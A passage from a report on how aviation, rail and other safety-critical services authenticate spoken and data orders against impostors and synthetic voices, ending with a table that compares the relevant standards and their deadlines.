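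- Separate national authorities would be easier to accept politically, but each aircraft or control centre would have to recognise many of them.
- A "bridge" authority would vouch for the national ones, so states could keep their own systems without each making separate arrangements with every other state.

Japan recommended the bridge, and the group agreed to consider all three further. Some states had also found gaps between their national security policies and ICAO's. The national policies apply to every sector of the economy, so a government cannot easily rewrite one for aviation alone, but it needs to close the gaps before it can join a regional framework.

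Nobody at the January 2026 meeting volunteered to chair the group, and ICAO warned that the group's work would suffer badly without a chair. The United States was willing to nominate somebody for the next meeting, planned for January 2027. The manual was already late, which Kanada and Lu attribute to ICAO's move from one central framework to several self-governing ones. These should be easier for states to accept but take more work to connect.

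Mixed fleets slow adoption even after states agree, because a control centre cannot reject unsigned messages while most aircraft still send them. Railways have the same problem with trains that cross between old and new networks. During the transition, an impostor can imitate older equipment, so the full benefit comes only when a service can reject unauthenticated orders.

Certification adds time because a change to security can also affect safety. EU-Rail argues that tests of FRMCS must cover dispatching procedures, the controls people use and what happens when part of the system fails. A radio that passes a laboratory test of its encryption could still be unsafe if an expired certificate prevented a driver from making an emergency call. Key management is also a long-term task. ICAO's panel has already proposed adding protection against quantum computers to its certificate policy, although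 the trust framework is not yet in use.

Many researchers, including the team that tested CPDLC, want faster progress. At a Las Vegas aviation conference covered by Aerospace America, Jon Haass, a cybersecurity professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, complained that conversations with controllers still had no authentication or digital signature. Nick Tsamis, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, said the possibility of deepfake controllers "keeps me up at night" because crews have no trusted way to confirm that a message comes from air traffic control.

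Operators and their suppliers have good reasons for caution. Bösendorfer-Baldun points out that even a small delay can disrupt a conversation between a pilot and a controller, and that some security methods common in offices add too much data to each packet of speech. According to EU-Rail, railways are wary of relying on public mobile networks because these cannot easily meet their strict requirements for reliability, speed and security. Many railways therefore prefer to build their own networks.

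The need to avoid delays and lost calls justifies long tests before anyone puts a new check in the path of live speech. It is a weaker reason for leaving a manual unfinished or a working group without a chair. It also does not explain why the standards for spoken orders still contain so little about impostors, since services can revise those standards without replacing any radios.

### Requirements and dates compared

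| Rule or standard | Status | Date | Does it cover voice? | Does it name synthetic speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO internet-protocol network | Binding on states unless they declare a difference; local policy decides the level of security | 27 November 2025 | Only on the ground | No |
| ICAO trust framework | Guidance; one of three manuals still in draft | None | No | No |
| LDACS | In development | Target of 2028 | Mainly data | No |
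| RTCA and EUROCAE network standards | Voluntary | Published in 2023 and 2024 | No | No |
| EU Part-IS | Binding | 22 February 2026 | Not specifically | No |
| New US air traffic control system | Government programme | End of 2028 | Yes, but with no announced check on the speaker | No |
| FRMCS and EU interoperability rules | Rules binding; final FRMCS specification not yet part of them | Version 3 around the end of 2026; first commercial use from 2028 | Yes | No |
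| US signed caller identification | Binding on internet-based networks; proposed for older ones | From June 2021; older networks two years after a final rule | The number, not the voice | No |
| US next-generation 911 | Binding on phone companies after a local request | Six or 12 months after the request | Carries calls without checking voices | No |
| P25 and TETRA | Voluntary unless a contract requires them | TETRA revised in October 2022; no common deadline | Yes, through radios and encryption | No |
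| NERC COM-002-4 | Binding | July 2016 | Yes, but it checks understanding | No |
| NERC CIP-012-2 | Binding | July 2026 | Companies may leave it out | No |
| US nuclear rule on threat warnings | Binding | Adopted in 2009 | Yes, it requires verification | No |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Revised in parts; component amendment in draft | No | No |
| ITU work on media authenticity | Voluntary | None | Audio content, not live orders | Yes |
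| EU AI Act's marking duty | Binding on providers of speech generators | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for products already on sale | Synthetic audio only | Yes |
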